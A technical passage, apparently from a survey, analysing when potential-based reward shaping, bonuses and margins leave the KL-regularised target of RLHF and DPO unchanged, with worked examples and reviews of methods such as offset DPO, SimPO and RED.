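The shaping terms add up to an ordinary reward for the whole response, so the prompt-only rule applies to their total. The total depends on the prompt alone exactly when Phi has the same value at every finished response to that prompt that the reference policy can produce. This is the terminal condition. More generally, a step reward leaves the KL-regularised target unchanged if and only if its total is the same for all such responses to a given prompt. For example, a nonzero constant reward per token changes the target whenever these responses differ in length.

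If the condition fails, the earlier bounds on the damage apply, with D as the difference between the largest and smallest potentials of finished responses to a prompt. The potentials of unfinished responses do not affect those bounds. Shaping is therefore a convenient way to build step rewards for text that meet the prompt-only rule. A developer can choose any potentials for unfinished responses, set those of finished responses to zero, and use the differences between successive potentials as the rewards.

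### A two-token example

Suppose each of the three responses in the running example has two tokens. A is "Yes" followed by a full stop, B is "Yes" followed by an exclamation mark, and C is "No" followed by a full stop. Their reference probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are still 1, 2 and 0, and beta is 1. The reference policy therefore begins with "Yes" 80% of the time.

Suppose the prompt has a potential of 1, the partial response "Yes" has a potential of 2 and "No" has a potential of 3. Shaping then adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the reward for the first token if it is "Yes" and 3 − 1 = 2 if it is "No". The second added reward depends on the potentials of the finished responses. The table compares setting these all to zero with setting them to 2, 1 and 3, as a developer might if they scored finished and unfinished text with the same function.

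| Response | First token | Second token, final potentials all 0 | Total | Second token, final potentials 2, 1, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | +2 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +2 |

With final potentials of zero, shaping lowers the total reward of every response by 1, so the target stays at (0.360, 0.587, 0.053). "No" gets a higher reward than "Yes" at the first token, but the reward at the second token cancels that advantage.

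With final potentials of 2, 1 and 3, the added totals change the rewards from 1, 2 and 0 to 2, 2 and 2. All three responses now have the same reward, so the target is the reference policy, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The added term has the form the theorem requires at every step, yet it removes the original reward's entire effect on the target.

The repair that Grześ abandoned gives an intermediate result. If the developer includes the first token's shaping reward but omits the second's, the totals are 1, 1 and 2. Up to a constant, this adds 1 to C's reward, and the target policy becomes (0.330, 0.538, 0.132).

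### A discount that the objective does not use

Textbook shaping includes gamma. If a developer copies the formula with gamma = 0.99 into an objective that has no discount, the potentials no longer cancel. Adding up gamma Phi(s_(t+1)) − Phi(s_t) over the response gives

    gamma Phi(s_T) − Phi(s_0) − (1 − gamma) [ Phi(s_1) + Phi(s_2) + ... + Phi(s_(T−1)) ]

The terminal condition removes the first term, and the second depends only on the prompt. The third depends on every partial response, so the policy can reduce it by generating different text.

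The residue is small for each token but grows with length. Suppose every partial response has a potential of 1 and finished ones have 0. With gamma = 0.99, a response of 100 tokens has a residue of −0.99 and one of 500 tokens has a residue of −4.99. The shaping now acts as a length penalty, and the longer response loses 4 more units of reward than the shorter one. With beta = 1, this divides the odds of the longer response relative to the shorter one by about 55. If the potentials are negative, the residue favours longer responses instead.

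The size of the residue also depends on an arbitrary choice. Adding 10 to every unfinished response's potential makes no difference to the target when the discounts match, but it makes the length penalty in this example eleven times as large when they don't. The reverse mismatch, in which the objective has a discount and the shaping doesn't, leaves a residue with the opposite sign:

    (1 − gamma) [ Phi(s_1) + gamma Phi(s_2) + ... + gamma^(T−2) Phi(s_(T−1)) ]

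In both cases, the shaping term must use the same gamma as the objective, which is 1 for most preference training.

### DPO's token rewards as a shaped reward

DPO is the clearest case of shaping in preference training, although no one adds the shaping on purpose. Its original derivation treats a response as one action. Rafailov and Hejna's 2024 derivation treats each token as an action, and it starts from the optimal value of a partial response under the KL-regularised objective. That value is zero for finished responses, and one works it out backwards from there:

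    V*(s) = beta log [ sum over a of pi_ref(a|s) exp( ( r(s,a) + V*(s') ) / beta ) ]

For the prompt itself, V*(x) equals beta log Z(x). The optimal policy chooses each token with probability

    pi*(a|s) = pi_ref(a|s) exp( ( r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s) ) / beta )

and taking logarithms gives

    beta log( pi*(a|s) / pi_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s)

The left side is the implicit reward of a single token, and the right side is the true step reward plus a shaping term with V* as the potential. V* is zero at every finished response, so the terminal condition holds and the rewards over the whole response sum to r(x,y) − V*(x), the same per-prompt shift as in the one-action derivation.

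In the two-token example, V* is 1.329 for the prompt, 1.497 after "Yes" and 0 after "No". The true reward comes only with the second token, but the implicit rewards at the first token are 0.169 for "Yes" and −1.329 for "No", because the first token changes V*. After "Yes", the implicit reward is −0.497 for the full stop and 0.503 for the exclamation mark. After "No", it is 0 for the full stop. The totals are −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329, which are the implicit rewards of A, B and C from before.

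Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper generalises this. For any reference policy and any positive beta, every class of step rewards that the Bradley-Terry model allows can be represented by the implicit token rewards of some policy, provided V* is zero at all terminal states. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward, as long as both responses in each comparison start from the same prompt and run to the end.

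The proviso at the end of the theorem is important. The paper defines two step rewards as equivalent if they differ by Phi(s') − Phi(s) for some potential Phi, but places no condition on Phi at the end of the text. Taken literally, this definition makes all rewards for text equivalent, including a reward and its negative. The theorem still holds because the potential used in its proof, V*, is zero at the end.

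The potential also has a counterpart in a language model's logits, the scores that the model gives each possible next token and converts to probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits at one state doesn't change the probabilities. If we interpret the logits as estimates of future reward, this arbitrary number at each unfinished state corresponds to the potential.

This explains how DPO can assign credit to individual tokens when people have compared only whole responses. Rafailov and Hejna's team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They introduced two errors into a summary about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit token rewards changed mainly at the altered words. The evidence is a few worked examples, with no measure of how often the method succeeds. Even a perfectly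 trained model would give r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s) rather than the step reward r(s,a). Many step rewards with the same totals lead to the same policy, so they can't be told apart by inspecting it. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar identity to supervised fine-tuning, again setting the value to zero at the end of the text.

A program that searches for the text with the highest total of step rewards and beta log pi_ref would normally need an estimate of V* to judge partial responses. Because the values cancel in the telescoping sum, it can instead search for the text with the highest probability under the optimal policy. In a test on 256 held-out prompts with GPT-4 as judge, keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised the DPO model's win rate by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate dropped.

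### What policies and comparisons reveal about a step reward

The same freedom can make a reward ambiguous when inferring it from data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* determines exactly how much ambiguity remains with each kind of data. The results assume discounted environments with finitely many states, unlimited data and a potential of zero at terminal states.

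An optimal policy gives the least information about the reward. Theorem 3.2 assumes that the policy is optimal without a penalty or entropy bonus and gives some probability to every optimal action. Such a policy determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal in each state. A new reward r_2 meets this condition if there is a function Psi for which the average of r_2 + gamma Psi(s') is at most Psi(s), with equality exactly for the originally optimal actions. Psi is then the new value function. Potential-based shaping is one such change, and in text generation, lowering the reward for a non-optimal token by any amount is another.

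A soft-optimal policy chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. It reveals far more about the reward than a strictly optimal policy, because it shows the size of a preference between two tokens and not only which one is preferred. By Theorem 3.3, it determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the average fixed. In text, each token leads to only one next state, so only shaping remains.

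Theorem 3.9 covers labellers who compare complete paths and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Their choices determine the reward up to potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and up to arbitrary changes to the rewards for steps that can never occur. The potential must be the same because the theorem allows comparisons between paths that start in different states.

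Both responses in a language model preference pair answer the same prompt, so Phi(x) cancels, and a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the preferences. This is the per-prompt constant from DPO's reward classes, and it does not harm training. It matters when comparing scores across prompts, for example to discard the prompts with the lowest rewards, because the preference data does not determine those differences.

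A reward can't be shaped freely if it must also predict comparisons of unfinished text. Shaping changes the total reward for a partial response by Phi(s_t) − Phi(x), so a labeller who prefers "Yes" to "No" as a first token gives evidence about the potentials of both. Theorem 3.8 covers comparisons between path fragments of all kinds, down to single steps, which together determine the reward for every step that can occur. A shaped reward can therefore replace the original in training without changing the policy it aims at, yet predict the wrong labels for step-by-step comparisons.

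### Changing potentials and other extensions

A potential learned during training changes as training goes on. Bahrpeyma restates a 2012 theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that allows this, with a shaping reward of

    gamma Phi_(k+1)(s') − Phi_k(s)

where k counts the updates. The value used on arriving at a state must be the value used on leaving it, so that the two still cancel, and the terminal potential must not depend on the preceding action. If a developer updates the potential only between responses, each response has a single version of Phi, and the ordinary proof applies to it.

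Stored data can break this rule. Suppose the code keeps the old potential for the state that a token leaves and recomputes the potential of the state that it reaches. With no discount and final potentials of zero, the total for the response is

    −Phi_old(x) + [ Phi_new(s_1) − Phi_old(s_1) ] + ... + [ Phi_new(s_(T−1)) − Phi_old(s_(T−1)) ]

which depends on the response. Recomputing both potentials with the current version avoids the problem.

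In 2003 Wiewiora and two colleagues proposed shaping with a potential Phi(s,a) that scores actions as well as states. The shaping terms then add up to −Phi(s_0,a_0), which depends on the first action, so the learner has to correct for it when choosing actions. The problem is easy to see in text, where a state and a token together are the next state. In the two-token example, potentials of 2 for "Yes" and 3 for "No" would give totals of −2, −2 and −3, which would move the target to (0.372, 0.607, 0.020) even with zero potential at the end.

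In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting any reward into a potential that depends on the state, the action and time. Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts. For text, no such conversion could work in general, because every reward is already a potential difference, and finding the potential does not stop a reward from changing the optimal policy.

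Behboudian's group proposed fading out the bonus instead, multiplying it by a coefficient that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount per episode until it reaches zero. The objective's optimum differs from the original until the bonus is gone. The guarantee therefore applies to the last stage of training, which must be long enough for the policy to unlearn whatever it learned from the bonus.

Forbes and colleagues' own method keeps the bonus but adjusts it whenever it would change which actions are best. This guarantee is exact only if the method's learned estimates of future task reward and future bonus are exact. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare, the method did better than an unmodified exploration bonus, but the fading bonus and two methods that give a bonus and later subtract it did not. The terminal condition requires that later subtraction, so meeting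 it in this game removed much of the bonus's benefit.

However, their guarantee doesn't carry over to the KL-regularised target. It allows the total bonus to differ between responses as long as the best actions stay best, but every such difference changes the target. For example, adding 1 to C would pass their test but change the target.

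## Bonuses and margins inside a preference loss

RLHF maximises a reward, so a developer can add a term to that reward. DPO has no separate reward, so developers put the term inside the logistic function, next to the implicit reward, where it has a different effect. A bonus for a response makes the policy less likely to give it, and a margin can move the optimum by an amount that depends on which responses people compared.

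### The optimum with a fixed bonus

Call a bonus b(x,y) fixed if it doesn't depend on the policy under training, and write r_hat(x,y) for the implicit reward. With the bonus, the DPO loss for one pair is

    −log sigma( [ r_hat(x,y_w) + b(x,y_w) ] − [ r_hat(x,y_l) + b(x,y_l) ] )

Only the bonus gap, b(x,y_w) − b(x,y_l), affects this loss.

Suppose there are unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the comparisons link all the responses to each prompt. For two responses y1 and y2, let p be the share of people who prefer y1, and let g be the difference between their total scores, including the bonuses. The average loss on the pair is

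    −p log sigma(g) − (1 − p) log sigma(−g)

Its derivative is sigma(g) − p, so the loss is smallest when sigma(g) = p. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = sigma( r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) ), so the best g is the true reward difference. One policy can achieve this for every pair at once if its total score equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt:

    beta log( pi(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) + b(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)

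Solving for the policy gives

    pi(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) exp( ( r(x,y) − b(x,y) ) / beta ) / Z_b(x)

where Z_b(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The bonus appears in the target policy with a minus sign, so its effect is the opposite of a reward bonus in RLHF. In the three-response example, adding 1 to C's reward in RLHF raises C's probability under the target policy from 0.053 to 0.132. Adding 1 to C inside the DPO loss changes the target to (0.372, 0.607, 0.020), lowering C's probability from 0.053 to 0.020. The labels determine the total scores, so if the bonus adds one unit to C's score, the policy's contribution must be one unit smaller. The earlier limits on how far a term can move the target still apply, because they depend on the range of b, not its sign.

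A developer must therefore subtract a quality inside the loss to get more of it, and add it to get less. For example, R-DPO discourages long responses by adding a positive multiple of the length to each response's implicit reward. R-DPO is one of the objectives that *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compares with its own.

### Why a harmless bonus has no effect on training

If b depends only on the prompt, both responses in a pair receive the same bonus and it cancels, as beta log Z(x) does in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation. By the prompt-only rule, no other fixed bonus leaves the target policy unchanged.

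In an offline pairwise loss, a fixed bonus that preserves the target policy can't alter training. It cancels within each pair before the logistic function is applied, so the loss and every gradient update are the same as without it.

Potential-based shaping can speed up reinforcement learning because the learner receives the shaping rewards during the task. A DPO loss uses only the total shaping reward for each complete response. If the potential is zero at every finished response, that total is −Phi(x) for both responses in a pair, so it cancels and can't speed up training. Adding fixed values from a teacher model to the loss therefore can't speed up training without changing the target.

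This result assumes that the bonus is fixed and that both responses answer the same prompt. If the comparisons don't link all the responses, a bonus that differs between linked groups can also cancel, as long as it is constant within each group. In that case, the data doesn't determine a unique optimum with or without the bonus.

### A fixed bonus as a different reference policy

The bonus can be absorbed into the reference policy, because

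    beta log( pi / pi_ref ) + b = beta log( pi / ( pi_ref exp(−b/beta) ) )

DPO with a fixed bonus is therefore ordinary DPO with a reference policy proportional to pi_ref exp(−b/beta). In the example with a bonus of 1 for C, this new reference policy is (0.572, 0.343, 0.084), which makes C less likely before training uses any labels.

Conversely, by the same equation, changing the reference policy is equivalent to adding a fixed bonus. Removing the reference policy means adding b = beta log pi_ref(y|x), and the optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/beta). Liu and colleagues prove that the loss without a reference policy corresponds to maximising reward plus beta times the policy's entropy. In the three-response example, the target policy becomes (0.245, 0.665, 0.090).

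Liu and colleagues also tested removing or replacing the reference policy. With the best beta for each version, their Mistral 7B model scored 16.25 on AlpacaEval 2 with the usual reference. Without a reference, it scored 12.84 and its answers were about twice as long. They then kept the same starting model and used stronger models as the reference. The Mistral model's score rose to 20.25 with a later instruction-tuned Mistral as the reference, but fell to 15.37 with the much larger Llama 3 70B. Tulu 2 scored 10.46 with its own starting model as the reference, 11.17 with Llama 3 and 7.85 with the later Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference needs to be similar to the model being trained.

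### Margins that follow the label

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes several methods as losses that subtract a margin m from the preferred response's lead, as Llama 2's developers did for their reward model. Which response's lead is reduced depends on the label. If one person prefers y1 and another prefers y2, the loss subtracts m from y1's lead for the first label and from y2's lead for the second. A fixed bonus for y1 would favour y1 under both labels, so no function b(x,y) can reproduce a positive constant margin when labels disagree.

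The optimum for one pair is still easy to calculate. With g as the implicit reward difference, the average loss is

    −p log sigma(g − m) − (1 − p) log sigma(−g − m)

Write o = p/(1 − p) for the odds in the labels, k = exp(m), and u = exp(g) for the odds that the implicit rewards predict. Setting the derivative to zero gives

    u² − k (o − 1) u − o = 0

    u = [ k (o − 1) + sqrt( k² (o − 1)² + 4o ) ] / 2

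Without a margin, k = 1 and the predicted odds u equal the label odds o. If 75% of people prefer y1, both are 3. A margin of 1 raises the optimal u to e + sqrt(e² + 3), or about 5.94, a predicted preference of 85.6%. With beta = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy's odds also rise from 3 to 5.94. With beta = 0.1, the same margin multiplies the policy's odds by about 930, because the reward difference is divided by beta before it affects the policy.

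The margin doesn't change the optimal difference when people are evenly split. When nearly everyone agrees, it increases that difference by almost m. In between, it exaggerates the preference without reversing it.

These exaggerated differences are inconsistent across pairs. In the three-response example, B's reward is 1 above A's, and A's is 1 above C's. With a margin of 1, the best implicit reward difference for each of these pairs is 1.648, which would put B 3.295 above C. But the best difference for B over C, whose rewards differ by 2, is 2.878. No policy can match all three differences, so the optimum depends on which pairs are in the dataset and how often each occurs.

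| Pairs compared, equally often | B over A | A over C | Optimal policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, A with C | 1.648 | 1.648 | (0.238, 0.743, 0.018) |
| A with B, B with C | 1.648 | 1.231 | (0.236, 0.736, 0.028) |
| A with C, B with C | 1.231 | 1.648 | (0.319, 0.656, 0.025) |
| All three pairs | 1.541 | 1.541 | (0.257, 0.721, 0.022) |

Without the margin, all four datasets lead to the same policy, (0.360, 0.587, 0.053). If the margin is added, two developers with the same annotators, reference policy and beta can aim at different policies because they chose different pairs to compare.

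The calculation assumes many labels for each pair, but preference datasets often have only one. For a pair with one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whether or not there is a margin, so an unrestricted policy has no finite optimum. The margin then affects how quickly the gradient's weight shrinks. When the preferred response leads by 2, that weight is 0.119 without a margin and 0.269 with a margin of 1.

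A margin can also limit the gap if the loss is squared instead of logistic. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO from 2023, minimises the squared distance between the gap in log probability ratios and a fixed target t. If a share p prefers y1, the best gap is (2p − 1)t, which is t/2 when p is 75% and reaches its maximum of t when everyone prefers y1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* credits this margin with a regularising effect that DPO lacks. A margin inside a logistic loss widens the gap instead.

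### Offset DPO and the strength of a preference

An ordinary label gives the same information whether the preferred response is slightly better or the rejected one is dangerous. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add a margin to reflect the difference. Their method, offset DPO, uses

    m = alpha f( score(x,y_w) − score(x,y_l) )

where the scores come from a classifier or human ratings, f is an increasing function, and alpha sets the strength.

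"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" justifies the loss with a model of noisy judgement, in which independent Gumbel noise is added to each response's implicit reward. The chance that y_w then scores higher than y_l is sigma(r_hat(x,y_w) − r_hat(x,y_l)), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that it scores higher by more than m is sigma(r_hat(x,y_w) − r_hat(x,y_l) − m), which gives the offset loss. The derivation is correct, but for positive m it leaves out the cases in which neither response wins by m. When the implicit rewards are equal and m = 1, each response has a 26.9% chance of winning by more than 1, so neither does 46.2% of the time. A dataset that records only which response won has no label for that outcome, and treating every win in it as a win by m produces the exaggerated odds.

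The choice of f determines whether the offset has a consistent target. If f leaves the score difference as it is, the offset changes sign when the label does, so it is a fixed bonus of −alpha × score(x,y). With Bradley-Terry labels, the optimum is

    pi_ref(y|x) exp( ( r(x,y) + alpha score(x,y) ) / beta ) / Z(x)

If the score is also the reward behind the labels, adding an offset of alpha times the score difference gives the original target with beta divided by 1 + alpha. In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the score difference, so the offset for an outer pair is no longer the sum of the offsets for the neighbouring pairs. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the logarithm is 0 for each neighbouring pair but 0.693 for the outer pair.

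The logarithm is also negative when the scores differ by less than 1. A score difference of 0.1 gives an offset of −2.30, so the loss has a weaker training effect on that pair than DPO would. Much of the method's effect may therefore come from reducing the influence of close pairs. This would fit a comparison in which GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews. Models trained with the logarithm reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, while those trained with the plain difference reached that reward at a divergence of about 1.

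In the main sentiment test, Amini and colleagues trained models with many values of beta and identified those that no other model beat on both reward and drift. With 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, all of these models were trained with offset DPO, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% were. A smaller effective beta can't explain this, because the researchers varied beta for both methods. In a test on reducing toxic text, offset DPO cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. The advantage shrank with 10,000 pairs. The evidence is weaker for summaries of Reddit posts, where the scores came from people. GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summary to DPO's 48% to 62% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature, and the test used only 100 prompts.

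### SimPO and the constant margin

SimPO uses the same margin, gamma, for every pair. It also drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over tokens:

    −log sigma( (beta/|y_w|) log pi(y_w|x) − (beta/|y_l|) log pi(y_l|x) − gamma )

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Meng and colleagues justify the margin by analogy with classifiers, which often generalise better to new data when training requires a wider separation between classes. They also note that statisticians call such a term in a Bradley-Terry model a "home advantage". That comparison is imperfect, because a home team is known before the match. A real home advantage is a fixed bonus, while SimPO's margin always counts against the winner.

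In tests by Meng and colleagues, removing the margin lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for a Mistral model without earlier instruction tuning, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for an instruction-tuned one. DPO scored 15.1% and 26.8%, respectively. As the margin, gamma, increased, the model's scores ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. A larger margin also lowered the average log-likelihood of preferred responses. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between learning the reward and keeping probabilities well calibrated. Some loss of calibration is expected from the optimum for a single pair, because a margin makes the predicted preference stronger than the preference in the labels.

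The margin's benefit doesn't carry over to ordinary DPO. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) added a margin to DPO on Llama 3 8B, and performance fell steadily as the margin grew. At the value in their main comparison, the length-controlled win rate fell from 41.88% to 41.70%. When DPO also averaged over tokens, it fell from 44.27% to 42.77%. They conclude that SimPO's margin replaces the missing reference policy. On this reading, a hidden reference policy favours the preferred response by the same per-token ratio in every pair. *AlphaPO* (2025) similarly describes SimPO as replacing DPO's reference term, which varies between pairs, with a constant.

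This hidden policy can't exist for every dataset. If B beats A, A beats C and B beats C, equal log-ratios for the first two pairs make the third twice as large, so all three can't be equal. The policy can exist for Zhao and colleagues' data, where each prompt has one pair with one label, made from the best and worst of five responses. In that case a margin has the same effect as a fixed bonus, so it can be absorbed into the reference policy. Mixing the hidden policy with the usual reference raised the win rate from 44.27% to 47.45%, which supports their interpretation for this kind of data.

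*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) links the margin to overconfident false statements, because with a margin, training keeps pushing the two responses apart after the preferred one is already likelier. The gradient's weight is still half its maximum when the average log-probabilities differ by gamma/beta, and it fades gradually after that, so the push doesn't end at that point as the paper describes. Plain DPO also keeps pushing after the implicit rewards are equal, so the margin strengthens an existing pressure.

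In a more recent comparison of whole methods, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 DPO variants, five times each, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 percentage points worse. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored highest, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%, but there is no usable estimate of how much results vary between runs at that size.

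Li's settings make the result hard to apply to SimPO as its developers use it. With beta = 0.1 and gamma = 0.5, the margin corresponds to a gap of 5 in average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5 and a gamma of 0.5 to 1.5, which give a gap of between 0.2 and 0.75. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the margin from the effects of SimPO's other two changes.

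### Auxiliary rewards that move the target on purpose

Sometimes a developer wants a different target, for example a model that satisfies its users but also writes for younger readers. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, start from the KL-regularised objective and add an auxiliary reward R(x,y), with weight alpha and a learned baseline V(x) for each prompt. The new target is

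    pi*(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) exp( ( r(x,y) + alpha ( R(x,y) − V(x) ) ) / beta ) / Z(x)

To train towards it from preference pairs, solve for the reward behind the labels:

    r(x,y) = beta log( pi*(y|x) / pi_ref(y|x) ) + beta log Z(x) − alpha ( R(x,y) − V(x) )

Z(x) and V(x) cancel within each pair, so the DPO loss contains the implicit reward difference minus alpha times the difference in R. The minus sign inside the loss moves the policy towards responses with a high R.

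The correct sign can also be positive if the labels mean something else. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, have one set of labels for which response is better and another for which is more costly, for instance because it is harmful. They first train a policy with ordinary DPO on the reward labels, then hold its implicit reward r_1 fixed. For the cost labels, with y_h the costlier response and y_c the cheaper one, a second policy minimises

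    −log sigma( (1/lambda) [ ( r_1(x,y_h) − r_hat(x,y_h) ) − ( r_1(x,y_c) − r_hat(x,y_c) ) ] )

At the optimum, r_hat equals r_1 minus lambda times the cost, up to a constant for each prompt. The new policy's score has a minus sign in the loss because it should fall when cost rises, so the fixed term r_1 has a plus sign. Wei and colleagues prove that this procedure has the same optimal policies as RLHF with a reward model, a cost model and the combined reward r − lambda × cost.

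Badrinath and colleagues object to putting an auxiliary reward R inside a pairwise loss, as an earlier method called MODPO does. Each label pushes the preferred response up even if R strongly favours the rejected one, and the push almost vanishes when R's disagreement is large. With enough labels, this weighting is how the loss reaches the right target. Suppose 75% of people prefer y1, but the weighted auxiliary reward of y2 is 5 higher. When the implicit rewards are equal, each label for y1 has a weight of 0.007 and each label for y2 has a weight of 0.993. Multiplying by each side's share of the labels gives 0.005 for y1 and 0.248 for y2, so training moves towards y2. But if the dataset has only one label for the pair, and it favours y1, nothing pushes towards y2. The objection is therefore valid for sparse data, but not for the target.

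Badrinath and colleagues avoid the problem by training with a term beside the preference loss:

    −eta exp( alpha ( R(x,y) − V(x) ) / beta ) log pi(y|x)

This term raises the likelihood of responses in the dataset, especially those with a high auxiliary reward. It needs no pairs, but V(x) no longer cancels and instead scales the term by a different factor for each prompt, which changes its balance with the preference loss. The optimum of the combined loss also isn't generally the pi* from the derivation. For example, if people are indifferent between all responses, pi* is the policy the likelihood term alone would produce. A DPO loss would still pull towards the reference policy, so the combined optimum lies between those two policies.

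The method was tested on five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters, using KTO, a preference method that doesn't need pairs, as the base. Safety had 95% of the weight in the auxiliary reward, and ease of reading had 5%. GPT-4 judged the models' answers better than the dataset's preferred responses 32.3% of the time, compared with 22.1% for MODPO and 20.2% for KTO alone. For the most unsafe tenth of prompts, a classifier compared each answer with the dataset's preferred response in six categories, including toxicity, insults and threats. The models' answers were less safe in 28.2% of these comparisons, compared with 46.8% for MODPO and 45.7% for KTO.

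The data was difficult for a pairwise method, since the preferred response was less safe than the rejected one in 22.2% of pairs and harder to read in 54.1%. But some of the improvement may come from the likelihood term keeping the policy close to ordinary supervised training, rather than from the auxiliary reward. The supervised models that training started from scored 29.4% and 36.2% on the same two measures, better than both MODPO and KTO.

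## Published claims of an unchanged optimum, tested

Several papers on language models add a reward for each token or step and cite Ng and colleagues' theorem as proof that the optimal policy stays the same. For text, fitting the theorem's formula proves little, because every step reward does. The claim depends on whether the added rewards have the same total for every finished response to a prompt.

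Five methods show how an added term can preserve or change the optimal policy. *RED* (Li, Li et al., 2024) divides a reward model's score among the tokens of a response. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko et al., 2025) introduces Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), which trains a small model with DPO and adds a signal from a larger teacher model. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) uses a Thinking Reward Model (TRM) to give correct answers a higher reward when their reasoning is better. *TACO* (Feng, Wu et al., 2026) rewards a model that works on images for running code that corrects its answer. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) predicts how much of a response remains and proposes using the prediction as a potential.

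TRM and TACO start from an automatic answer checker and not from human preferences, but the rule about totals is the same.

| Method | Total of the added term over a finished response | Same for every response to a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| RED | minus the reward model's score for the prompt alone | yes |
| TVKD, if finished responses have value zero | minus the teacher's value for the prompt | yes |
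| TVKD, if the teacher's logits set the final value | the teacher's value for the response minus its value for the prompt | no |
| TRM | a bonus for good reasoning, paid only for correct answers | no |
| TACO | correctness after using the tool minus correctness before | no |
| Length Value Model, with no discount and a final value of zero | minus the length value of the prompt | yes |

### Token rewards that leave the total alone

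The output layer that scores a finished response can also score every partial one, and RED pays each token the change in that score:

    reward for token t = R(x, first t tokens) − R(x, first t−1 tokens)

The intermediate scores cancel, so a response's total reward is R(x,y) − R(x), where R(x) is the score of the prompt with no response. This differs from the original reward by R(x), which depends only on the prompt, so the KL-regularised target is unchanged.

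In the two-token example, suppose the reward model gives 0.5 to the prompt alone, 1.4 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". RED then assigns token rewards of 0.9 and −0.4 to A, 0.9 and 0.6 to B, and −0.2 and −0.3 to C. The totals are 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5, each 0.5 below the original reward. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for partial ones may be poor, but errors in them can't affect the totals.

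Li and colleagues give two arguments for the unchanged optimum. The first, which is correct, is that R(x) depends only on the prompt, so the original reward and RED's reward belong to the same class in Rafailov and colleagues' theory of DPO. The second treats R as a potential function. This needs more care, because adding every change in R to the original reward would give a total of 2R(x,y) − R(x), which has the same effect on the target policy as halving beta. RED avoids this because its token rewards replace the final reward. This is equivalent to shaping with R as the potential of unfinished responses and zero as the potential of finished ones.

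RED can also mix its token rewards with the original reward. If the token rewards have weight w, the total reward is R(x,y) − w R(x). The subtracted term depends only on the prompt x, so every mixture has the same target policy. These results assume that rewards are not discounted.

Li and colleagues tested how much the division of reward among tokens matters. They added random noise to every token's reward except the last one's, which they adjusted to keep the total fixed. Even with noise as large as the spread of the rewards within a response, training did better than with a single reward at the end.

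The RED paper's appendix also contains a proof that shaping leaves the advantage unchanged. A token's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point, and PPO bases its updates on it. With an exact critic, RED would therefore give PPO the same updates as the original reward. Any benefit has to come from helping an inexact critic or from better estimates based on limited samples.

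On Nectar, a dataset of chat prompts, PPO with RED raised LLaMA-7B's average reward-model score from 1.455 to 3.475. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of the supervised model it started from. The trained model won 59.5% of comparisons and lost 20.5% with RED, compared with 33.5% and 31.5% without it.

The other two models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, improved less. RED raised their reward scores, but they had more losses as well as more wins in GPT-4's judgments. The gap between wins and losses rose from 12.5 to 13 percentage points for LLaMA3 and fell from 6.5 to 5 for Qwen2.5. On summaries of Reddit posts, the gap grew for LLaMA and Qwen2.5 and shrank slightly for LLaMA3.

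RED's results with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) are harder to explain. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward for other responses to the same prompt. If it uses the total reward for each response, R(x) cancels and RED changes nothing. Yet in a test that rewarded helpfulness and penalised harm, adding RED to RLOO raised the helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270 and the harm score from 0.852 to 2.049. Either the code did something other than total the token rewards, or results vary a lot between runs.

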